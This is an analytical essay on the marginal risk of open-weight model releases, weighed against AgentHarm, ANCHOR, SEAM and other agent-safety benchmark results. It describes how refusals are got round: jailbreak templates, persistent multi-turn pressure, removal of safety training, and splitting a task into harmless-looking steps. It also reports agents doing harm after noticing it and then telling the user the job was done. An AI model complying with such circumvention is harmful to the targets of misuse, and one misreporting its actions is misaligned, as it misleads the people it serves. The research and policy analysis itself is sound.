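# What weak refusal by closed AI agents implies for the marginal risk of releasing open-weight models

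## What is the argument, and what does marginal risk mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run, modify and share. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service, where the developer can change it, withdraw it or monitor how people use it. People disagree about whether developers should keep publishing the weights of their most capable models. In July 2026 over a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter in favour. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic was the most notable company not to sign, and it put out a statement supporting open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities".

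The usual worry about open weights is misuse, because once the weights are public, no company can block a criminal from using the model. This assumes that a company's control over a closed model makes a difference, and some test results cast doubt on that. AgentHarm is a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime, that take several steps and several software tools. The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model from 2024, completed about half of them without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). GPT-4o is an old model now, but the question its result raises does not depend on the exact figure. If a closed agent already completes a harmful task, what does releasing a comparable open-weight model add?

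### Agents, safeguards and refusals

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Software around the model gives it a list of functions it can call, for example to place a trade or retrieve a patient's record. The model replies either in prose or with a structured call to one of these functions. The software runs the call and returns the result, and the model continues from there. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) use "agent" for the simplest case, an off-the-shelf model with a list of tools and no planning module or memory.

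Developers protect models against misuse through safety training and system-level safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Safety training makes a model decline harmful requests. System-level safeguards surround a hosted model and include classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring of how people use the service, and bans on abusive accounts. People who download an open-weight model get its safety training but avoid the developer's monitoring and bans. A developer may publish filters alongside the weights, but users can easily disable them (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. The result is a stripped model, an open-weight model whose safety training someone has removed after release.

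Safety training has mostly focused on text, and a model that refuses in a chat window may act differently when it has tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested a jailbreak on a model in a pharmaceutical setting. The model answered that it "must follow data protection protocols" but, in the same run, called functions to query clinical data and export a regulatory document, using parameters that the rules forbade. Anyone who read only the text would have counted this as a refusal.

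Gupta and colleagues looked for the same gap in five open-weight models. They wrote each harmful request in matched versions, with and without tools, and counted only the cases where the model had refused in chat. Under ordinary prompting, the models made an unsafe tool call in between 10 and 52 per cent of those cases, depending on the model. The puzzle is therefore about agentic refusal, which means an agent's refusal to carry out a harmful task when it has the tools to do it.

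Researchers measure agent safety with two numbers that are easy to confuse. The refusal rate is the share of runs in which the agent declined. The harm score measures how much of the harmful task the agent completed. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on AgentHarm, a second language model scores each run from 0 to 1 against a rubric for that task, with partial credit. The benchmark counts a run as refused if a refusal appears at any point, even after several tool calls, so a refused run can still have a harm score above 0. An agent that never refuses can also get a low harm score if it is bad at the task.

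### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. "Marginal" has its economic sense of "extra" here and does not mean "small". If R stands for the expected harm from misuse, then

marginal risk = R(world with the release) − R(world without the release)

and the world without the release is the baseline. The subtraction is trivial. Nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding what belongs in the baseline and in estimating either term.

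*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) largely brought the idea into the open-weights debate in this form. (A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to their own uses.) The paper defines the marginal risk of open models as "the extent to which these models increase societal risk by intentional misuse", compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The definition excludes accidents, and the paper sets aside scenarios in which an AI system takes over.

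NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adopted a similar notion in the 2024 report that a presidential order had required of it. Its marginal risks and benefits are the "additional risks and benefits that widely available model weights introduce" over those of models that are not open, or of other technologies. NTIA then set three conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them to count:

1. The risk is greater for capable models with public weights than for capable models without them. A risk that arises equally from both is not marginal.
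2. The risk is greater than the one people already face from weaker AI models and from products such as internet search engines.
3. The risk comes from future open-weight releases, over and above the open-weight models already in circulation.

By this definition, a harmful task that closed and open-weight agents complete equally well, with equal consequences, adds no marginal risk. NTIA wanted the comparison to keep governments from restricting open weights more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it warned that the comparison "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" whenever equally unsafe models exist. It also conceded that researchers mostly study models after release, so their results describe the baseline well but give governments little evidence about the next model, where it matters most.

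### The framework, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues turned their definition into a six-step procedure adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They tried it on two misuses. One is automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to find exploitable flaws in other software. The other is digitally altered intimate imagery, in which someone makes sexual pictures of a real person without consent.

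The analyst first identifies the threat, including the type of misuse, how it would be carried out, who would do it and with what resources. "Cybersecurity risk" is too broad a category because finding vulnerabilities and writing malware need separate analyses, and a lone hacker works differently from a state.

The next part is the existing risk, which is the harm people already do without open models. Attackers have long used automated tools to find flaws. People have also long used Photoshop to fake intimate images, and a Telegram bot using older machine-learning techniques produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.

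The third step covers existing defences. Organisations defend against attackers who hunt for flaws by layering their protections, running the same detection tools on their own systems first and paying outsiders who report bugs. Defences against fake imagery are weaker. The software runs on ordinary consumer devices, so the main defence left is online platforms' ability to take pictures down.

The analyst asks for evidence of marginal risk only after that. For vulnerability detection, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case of malicious users succeeding with an open model. They also doubted that a closed developer could reliably catch thieves by monitoring its users, because a thief's request to find a flaw looks much the same as a security tester's. For intimate imagery they found plenty of evidence. People had fine-tuned open image models (trained them further on new pictures) to depict particular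 individuals, and once such a model circulates, it takes no expertise to use. Developers of closed image models can put up guardrails, but users of open models can easily get round such guardrails.

Because defences can improve, the fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Defenders can also use language models to search more widely for flaws. Nobody can withdraw an image model that runs on a phone, but the authorities can still pursue people who distribute models built for abuse.

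The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, the conclusion about vulnerability detection assumes that defenders will continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers, and will invest in using them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for vulnerability detection and considerable for intimate imagery. The finding on vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and should not be assumed to hold in 2026. By August of this year, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Kapoor and colleagues' paper also predates capable agents. Its examples of open models include Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, and most of the misuses it surveys involve a model producing text, sound or pictures for a person to use.

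The steps still apply to closed agents that comply with harmful requests. Their compliance raises the estimate of existing risk, because people can already do some of the harm without any new release. It also lowers the estimate of existing defences, because closed models' refusals are one of those defences and are unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues anticipated the second point. They warned analysts not to assume that closed releases are intrinsically safer, and told them to examine how well a closed service's safeguards work.

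Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They note that those studies may still be sound, but do not on their own show that open models increased the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, observes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

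When a study does make this comparison, the result depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared the company's open-weight model with three existing open-weight models and with a "helpful-only" version of o3, one of its closed models. The helpful-only version represented what a determined misuser could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The baseline therefore assumed that the closed model's refusals could fail. If the study had instead used o3 as ordinary users encountered it, with its refusals, the baseline would have been lower and the same open-weight model would have appeared to add more risk.

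Even a complete analysis is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Two readings of the same finding

People who learn that closed agents comply with harmful requests tend to draw one of two lessons about open weights. Reading A takes the finding as reassurance:

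1. Closed agents carry out many harmful tasks when a user asks.
2. So people who want help with such tasks can already get it.
3. An open-weight model of comparable ability offers them the same help and little more.
4. The marginal risk of a release is only what it adds to the help people already have.
5. Therefore releasing the open-weight model adds little risk.

Tse and colleagues come close to this when they write that an open model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. They immediately add that a comparison made on the day of release does not settle how much downstream harm may follow.

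Reading B takes the finding as an indictment of the closed agents:

1. Closed agents carry out many harmful tasks when a user asks.
2. An agent that does this falls short of any acceptable standard of safety.
3. A model that merely matches something below the standard has not thereby met the standard.
4. Therefore, that an open-weight model matches closed agents shows nothing about whether it is safe.

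NTIA's warning about equally unsafe systems is the core of this argument.

Both readings assume that closed agents refuse weakly, so neither applies where closed agents refuse reliably. The assumption holds for some closed agents on some tasks. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that closed models carried out harmful tasks far less often than open-weight ones, though they also left much of the harmless work undone.

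Where closed agents comply, the disagreement is about what a baseline is for. On Reading A, the baseline is a zero point for measuring change, while on Reading B, people are using it as a pass mark, and it is a bad one. In an invented example, a closed agent and an open-weight agent each complete 50 of 100 harmful tasks, so the difference is zero. If the closed developer then improves its safeguards and its agent completes only 5, the open-weight agent completes 45 more than the baseline, although it has not changed. That is the correct result for measuring what the release adds, because the help the model offers has become scarcer elsewhere. But it is absurd to judge whether the model is safe this way, because the answer would depend on a competitor's product.

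The two conclusions are compatible, because a release can add little risk even if the model is unsafe. They conflict only if someone infers that a release is acceptable because it adds little risk, or that it adds a great deal of risk because the comparison shows nothing about safety. Neither inference follows from the premises. Reading A also depends on the empirical question of whether a closed agent that completes a task in a test gives real misusers the same help that downloadable weights would. Reading B needs a standard of acceptable safety that does not come from the closed agents.

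## How often do closed agents carry out harmful tasks?

Both readings start from the claim that closed agents carry out many harmful tasks when a user asks. The main support so far is GPT-4o's result on AgentHarm, but most of the other closed models in the original study behaved quite differently.

### The 2024 benchmark

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) contains 110 base tasks, ten for each of 11 categories of harm, including fraud, harassment and terrorism. Each base task has four versions, which differ in whether the request spells out all the steps and whether it includes a hint about which tool to use first. All 440 resulting tasks are openly malicious. A typical task requires three or four different tools, and the agent usually has to use them in a sensible order and carry information from one to the next.

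Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 104 fake tools that imitate things such as a search engine or an email account and return canned replies, so nothing an agent does reaches the outside world. Using fake tools makes the tasks easier than real ones, so the researchers treat the results as a proxy for harm and note that being able to complete the tasks is not in itself a dangerous capability.

Ordinary code determines most of the harm score by running a list of checks for each task, such as whether the agent used the right tools. A language model grades only narrow points, such as whether a message is convincing. Each harmful task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which shows how well the agent uses the tools when it has no reason to refuse.

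The table shows results, in percentages, for requests made without a jailbreak. Both Mistral models count as open-weight here because Mistral had published their weights for research use. The Gemini figures leave out about 16 per cent of the tasks because of a technical fault.

| Model | Weights | Harm score | Refusal rate | Score on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | closed | 62.2 | 0.8 | 67.7 |
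| GPT-4o mini | closed | 62.5 | 22.0 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 48.4 | 48.9 | 89.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | closed | 11.1 | 83.7 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | closed | 20.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | closed | 14.4 | 85.2 | 66.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 13.5 | 85.2 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | closed | 7.4 | 75.5 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | closed | 20.7 | 69.2 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | closed | 15.7 | 78.4 | 64.6 |
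| Mistral Small 2 | open | 72.0 | 7.2 | 71.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | open | 82.2 | 1.1 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 3.1 | 93.9 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 14.0 | 70.5 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 4.3 | 91.2 | 38.6 |

The harm score and the refusal rate fit together in a simple way:

harm score ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × average score on runs without a refusal

GPT-4o refused 48.9 per cent of the tasks and scored 90.1 on the rest. Multiplying the share it didn't refuse by that score gives 46, and partial credit from refused runs accounts for the remaining couple of points in its overall harm score. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of GPT-4o, because it refused about half the tasks and did the rest nearly perfectly. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused fewer tasks than any of the Claude models, but it has the lowest harm score of the closed models because it scored only 29 on the tasks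 it didn't refuse. The Llama models' scores are also low partly because they often wrote tool calls that the software could not read.

The closed models' harm scores range from 7.4 to 62.5, and their refusal rates from under 1 to 85 per cent. Seven of the ten had harm scores below 21, and the three that scored far higher all came from OpenAI. The open-weight models varied even more, with Mistral Large 2 refusing about 1 per cent of tasks and the smallest Llama refusing 94 per cent. In 2024, who had trained a model therefore mattered much more than whether its weights were public. It is accurate to say that OpenAI's closed agents complied with harmful requests, but not that Anthropic's and Google's did.

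Some closed agents have much higher harm scores when the user makes a small effort to jailbreak them. Andriushchenko and colleagues slightly adapted an existing jailbreak template and used it on every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score rose from 13.5 to 68.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 15.7 to 56.1, while GPT-4o's reached 72.7. The jailbreak did not make the agents much less competent, but it failed on a few models, including Claude 3 Haiku and the largest Llama. These results support the premise better than the results without a jailbreak, at least for someone who can copy a template. They are also the least likely to last, because a closed developer can train its model against a published template or filter for it.

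A closed model's refusals also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer puts before the user's request. AgentHarm's standard prompt told the agent to use every tool it needed and never to ask follow-up questions. Adding a short instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusals from 48.9 to 82.6 per cent and cut its harm score to 16.6. A company that offers an agent to the public can easily add such an instruction, but a misuser who rents the model directly from its developer writes the system prompt and can leave the instruction out.

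### Plainly harmful requests in newer tests

Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tested command-line agents, which work in a computer's text terminal and can write and run code, handle files and browse the web over hundreds of steps. They used language models to pick out real crimes from 5,770 American court opinions, choosing those in which a computer would have helped, and to rewrite each one as a task in the neutral wording an offender might use. A panel of three models checked that each rewritten task still broke the same law. The main test used 300 of the 836 tasks that passed. Song and Qi also checked 30 tasks by hand and found that 26 kept the illegal intent. The other 4 would have helped with the original crime but were not explicitly illegal as worded, so an agent that complied with one of them has not clearly failed.

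When the user asked once, the closed models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash refused 100, 62 and 5 per cent of tasks respectively. Three large open-weight models refused between 55 and 72 per cent, and two small ones between 16 and 39 per cent. GPT-5.2 was therefore within the range of the large open-weight models, and Gemini-3-Flash refused less often than every open-weight model in the test, including one with only 8 billion parameters.

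Haiku's perfect record may be partly due to the software it ran in, because it used Anthropic's own Claude Code while the other models used an adapted version of Google's Gemini-CLI. The result does agree with the model card that Song and Qi cite, in which Anthropic reports that its 4.5 models refused 99.8 per cent of harmful tasks.

Song and Qi tested eight models on 30 tasks, using a simulated user who kept pressing over many turns, and every model eventually complied on every task. Claude Haiku 4.5 took much longer to comply than the open-weight models, about 20 turns on average against 4 or 5. Once it complied, though, its work got the second-highest score of the eight for harm and risk. The finding of full compliance depends on Song and Qi's judgement of two GPT-5.2 runs, which the automatic judge had marked as refusals but they counted as compliance after reading the output.

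For a determined misuser, then, the premise is true of every closed agent in this study if we consider only the model's own refusals. Song and Qi did not measure whether a provider would notice and ban a user who spent twenty turns on such a request.

In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) tested a safety gate on seven language models, using 208 scenarios from AgentHarm. The gate is a rule that restrains an agent or hands over to a human when a calculated risk score gets too high. Without it, only two of the models refused more than 80 per cent of the harmful tasks. The gate raised the refusal rate of one of those two from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent but made no difference to the other five models.

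Most of the models fell short of 80 per cent, which fits the premise but is weak evidence for it. Almohammadi and colleagues applied the gate to recordings of earlier runs, so no agent had to react to it, and they call the exercise a proxy. They also describe AgentHarm as having eight categories of tasks in which the harmful intent is not explicit, whereas the original has 11 categories and states the intent openly. Their percentages are not comparable with those in the table.

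The most quotable result about closed agents is probably the least reliable. *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, by Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of AgentHarm's harmful tasks in their plain form. The researchers then added MOSAIC, a scaffold (instructions and software around a model) that has the agent make a plan, check it for safety and then either act or refuse. With MOSAIC, GPT-4o refused 92 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5 91 per cent.

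GPT-5 probably did refuse some harmful tasks, even though the study recorded no refusals. It scored 0.11 on the harmful tasks and 0.68 on the harmless versions, and a model that never refused should score about the same on both. GPT-4o shows a similar gap, with 0.31 against 0.80, and it refused nearly half the tasks in the original AgentHarm study. Inability alone doesn't explain these gaps. The refusals most likely went unrecorded because the study counted them through a special refusal tool, which the scaffold supplies and the plain models lacked.

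Harm scores are a safer guide than refusal rates. The scaffold lowered GPT-4o's harm score from 0.31 to 0.07 and GPT-5's from 0.11 to 0.06, but with it, the models also refused 19 and 24 per cent of the harmless tasks, respectively. Even without the scaffold, GPT-5 did fairly little harm on this measure, despite its refusal rate of zero.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that small open-weight models trained with MOSAIC were safer than GPT-4o and GPT-5, but only the open-weight models had a safety scaffold in that comparison. When the closed models had it too, the two groups scored about the same on AgentHarm.

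### Harm from innocent instructions

Agents can also cause harm when nobody asks them to. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested this with 300 hand-written tasks for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The user's instruction is always innocent. In 159 of the tasks, the agent encounters a threat along the way, such as a phishing page or a fake pop-up. In the other 141, the agent causes harm by carrying out the instruction, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords.

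Each agent tried every task three times, and a task counted as harmful if any try caused harm. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm in 73 per cent of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48 per cent. Six open-weight agents all exceeded 90 per cent, and none ever explicitly refused. On OS-Harm, an older benchmark that Ding and colleagues class with tests of explicit threats, both Claude models did harm in about 9 per cent of tasks. Differences in the tasks don't fully explain this gap, because harmful outcomes also dropped substantially when the researchers rewrote their own innocent instructions as openly malicious ones.

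The researchers also tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet in a multi-agent system, where GPT-5 divided up the work and Sonnet carried out the pieces. The rate of harmful outcomes rose from 73 to 92.7 per cent. To find out why, they took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused on its own but complied with inside the system. Sonnet did harm in 28 per cent of them when it got the original instruction again, and in 79 per cent when it got the same job as a list of small steps. Each step looked harmless, and the model could not work out what the user wanted. Testing a closed model on its own can therefore overstate how safely it behaves inside someone else's product.

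This is less clearly relevant to misuse, because Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk covers only intentional misuse, and a user whose agent types a password into a phishing page is a victim. The tasks in which the agent does the damage itself are more relevant, because a malicious user can also word a request innocently. In that half of the benchmark, Sonnet did harm in 42 per cent of the fraud and forgery tasks, 50 per cent of the malware tasks and 75 per cent of the harassment tasks. Opus did harm less often in all three categories, but its rate for harassment was still 67 per cent. In some of these runs it read an abusive message in full and then forwarded it. Ding and colleagues suggest that its training covers writing such messages but not forwarding them.

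*SEAM*, from November 2026, tests the newest closed models and finds nearly the opposite. Its users are not malicious either, and no single page in its tasks looks dangerous. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the hot tub's temperature, and another says the client is pregnant and should avoid water that hot. The agent has to connect the two before it confirms the booking. Each of the 600 scenarios has a harmless version in which one detail makes the booking safe, and the researchers read the outcome from the booking site's own log instead of having a language model judge it.

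The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model took the harmful action and the percentage in which it finished the harmless version of the task. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Configuration | Took the harmful action | Finished the harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | 0.7 | 65.5 |
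| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6 | 83.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2 | 24.2 |
| Ten configurations of open-weight and flagship models | 17.5–91.6 | 91.8–99.6 |

Some of the closed models' apparent caution is failure to finish the task. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol looped until it ran out of steps in 93 per cent of the harmful runs, so its 0.2 per cent rate of completing harmful tasks is no evidence of good judgement. But inaction cannot explain the result for Claude Opus 5.5, which finished 78 per cent of the harmless bookings and none of the harmful ones. At low effort, GPT-6.1 Sol also clearly distinguished between the two. Both models were less useful as a result, and Opus 5.5 stopped before confirming about a fifth of the safe bookings.

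The gap is between the models of Anthropic and OpenAI and a mixed group of others, which *SEAM* does not sort by whether their weights are public. This group is not simply "open-weight models", because it includes flagship models such as Qwen3.8-Max that the researchers reached through an API, a developer's own online service. Most of the group could recognise the danger when someone pointed it out. When the user mentioned the hazard in one sentence of the instruction, the rate of harmful action fell to between 1 and 22 per cent.

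### Why agents do what they refuse in chat

Some of these failures come from the gap between chat and action that Gupta and colleagues measured. The five models they tested refused between 44 and 76 per cent of harmful requests in chat. Qwen3-14B was among the strictest in chat, refusing three quarters, yet it had the widest gap, at 52 per cent. Command R had the narrowest, at 10 per cent, mainly because it called a tool on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe. A system prompt with explicit safety rules lowered Gemma 3's rate from 25 per cent to 3, but Qwen3's only from 63 to 39.

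Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Earlier research had linked a particular pattern in these activations to refusal in chat. In four of the five models this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern was associated with unsafe calls. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then called no tool at all. The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the gap.

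Results from open-weight models can't be used to estimate how often closed agents carry out harmful tasks. In an older comparison that included closed models, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote part of AgentHarm as chat requests that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 73 per cent of the chat requests and 50 per cent of the matching agent tasks. For three Claude models the gap was only about 7 points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing 95.5 per cent in chat and 88.6 per cent as an agent. These closed models also refused less often as agents than in chat, but the difference was small for Anthropic's models, at least in 2024 and for openly malicious requests.

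Agents also tend to decide early whether a task is safe. When the Claude models in Ding and colleagues' tests refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered once they had started. Agents sometimes do harm even after noticing the danger. In *SEAM*, one DeepSeek model wrote out the conflict in its reasoning in more than 80 per cent of the runs in which it went on to do the harm, and then told the user that the job was done.

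### Where the premise holds

These percentages are not directly comparable. AgentHarm gives partial credit for a single run, while Ding and colleagues count a task as harmful if any of three runs goes wrong, which raises the figure. Song and Qi word their tasks neutrally, so a crime is harder to recognise than in AgentHarm's openly malicious tasks. Some studies simulate the tools and others use a working desktop, and the system prompt can change a model's refusal rate by tens of percentage points. Differences in method can matter a lot even on the same benchmark, where GPT-4o refused 49 per cent of harmful tasks in one study and none in another. Comparing models within one study is more reliable than comparing them across studies, but it can still mislead when the models run in different software.

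Only some closed agents refuse weakly when a user makes a plainly harmful request once. Gemini-3-Flash complied with nearly all of Song and Qi's tasks, GPT-5.2 with somewhat more than a third, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none. All three refuse weakly if the user persists. Even Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Opus, which are otherwise among the more careful models, refuse weakly when they are operating a desktop and the instruction sounds innocent.

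Of these studies, only *SEAM* includes the newest closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and no one in it asks for anything harmful, so it is harder to tell how often these models would carry out harmful tasks. In both *SEAM* and Ding and colleagues' tests, agents stopped more often when the danger was visible in the request. A model that avoids nearly every hidden harm would therefore probably refuse an openly harmful request. But this is a guess about a single request, and it may not hold for a user who keeps asking, since Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused everything until the user persisted.

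A misuser needs only one closed agent that complies and is good enough at the task, so Gemini-3-Flash's score of 5 per cent is a better guide to the help people can already get than Claude Haiku 4.5's perfect score.

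## When would weak closed agents mean that open weights add little?

Reading A treats closed and open-weight AI agents as substitutes, so someone who wants to break into a company's network has no reason to prefer one over the other.

### The case for Reading A

The argument is stronger if it covers every tool a misuser can reach instead of a single closed agent. A misuser can open accounts with several providers and reword a request after a refusal. Open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. A new release would then give misusers a worse tool than they already have, while honest users would gain a model they can inspect, adapt and run privately.

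Evidence from computer security offers some support. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND tested publicly available models on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set for less than $20. Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent, needed only plain prompts that showed no real knowledge of security, and a little human help when a process hung. RAND concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out complex attacks. These challenges are legitimate exercises, so the agent had little reason to refuse. But a misuser can present a real attack as an exercise, and Song and Qi's results suggest that closed agents often help with crimes when the request is worded neutrally.

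*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, also supports the view that open weights add little risk, but it starts from almost the opposite premise. On Reading A, closed agents already help misusers a great deal. The essay argues that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", so there was little evidence that open models were materially raising catastrophic risk above the baseline. It adds that model developers are not the only line of defence, since banks can block transactions and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

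RAND's results make the essay's premise hard to defend for hacking. Reading A does not rely on that premise, because its argument depends on how close open and closed models are, however capable both become. The essay concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one.

The same reasoning can also be used against restrictions on closed models. A Lawfare article describes freely available open-weight models as "extremely useful" for orchestrating various hacking tasks. If that is right, a closed developer can argue that its own refusals do little to limit what people can do.

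### A model of the best available tool

A simple model shows what Reading A needs. Suppose a misuser wants one harmful task done and picks the tool most likely to do it. Let q be the chance that the tool can do the task if it cooperates, r the chance that it refuses any one attempt, and n the number of attempts the misuser can make before the provider cuts off access. The tool refuses all n attempts with probability rⁿ, so

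value of a tool = q × (1 − rⁿ)

marginal risk = best value with the release − best value without it

Here "risk" means the chance that one misuser completes one task. To estimate expected harm, an analyst would also need to know how many misusers there are, how much damage each success does and how well defences hold.

In an invented example, a closed agent can do 60 per cent of the tasks (q = 0.6), refuses 80 per cent of attempts (r = 0.8) and allows five attempts (n = 5). Its value is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 0.40. An open-weight model with its refusals removed (r = 0) can do only 40 per cent of the tasks (q = 0.4), so its value is also 0.40 and releasing it adds almost nothing.

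If the closed developer improves its safeguards and the refusal rate rises to 0.98, the closed agent's value falls to 0.06 and the same open-weight model adds 0.34.

The table shows what this open-weight model adds for other refusal rates and numbers of attempts, with the closed agent's ability still at 0.6.

| Closed agent's refusal rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
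|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

If an agent refuses 98 per cent of attempts, a misuser who gets fifty attempts can still extract nearly as much help from it as from the open-weight model. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the refusal rate, and it depends on the provider's monitoring and bans, which most refusal benchmarks do not test. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept refusing Song and Qi's persistent user for about 20 turns on average. If every turn counts as a separate attempt, that corresponds to a refusal rate of roughly 0.95. In the table's middle row, the release adds a lot if the provider bans the user after five turns and nothing if it allows fifty.

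The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so one refusal does not predict another. But an agent might instead refuse 80 per cent of tasks however often the user asks, and accept the rest immediately. Extra attempts would then be useless. The closed agent in the first example would be worth only 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, and the open-weight model would add 0.28 instead of nothing. Song and Qi's user eventually got every model to comply on every task, which suggests that few refusals are fixed. Later attempts could still be less likely to succeed, for instance if a provider watches an account more closely after the first few refusals.

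The model also exposes a problem with the phrase "comparable ability" in Reading A. The release adds nothing only if

q of the open-weight model ≤ q of the closed agent × (1 − rⁿ)

If the two models are equally capable, this holds only when the closed agent's refusals never succeed in the end. With q = 0.6 for both models and the closed agent's original safeguards, the release would add 0.20. Reading A requires the open-weight model to be enough worse than the closed agent to cancel out the advantage of never refusing.

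### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best evidence on ability comes from hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests had put the lag at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

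One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a compiled program does. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, ranging from technically minded novice to expert, and each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

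The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for hacking. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model may stall because it lacks either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

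A lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models supports Reading A, because by the time an open-weight model comes out, a closed model of the same ability has usually been on sale for some time, and often a better one has too. But the lag compares only what the models can do when they cooperate, so it reflects the two values of q and leaves out rⁿ.

The same limitation affects a test of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. AISI ran the test with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. The two organizations also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser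 and asked them to build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The leading models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not do so in any.

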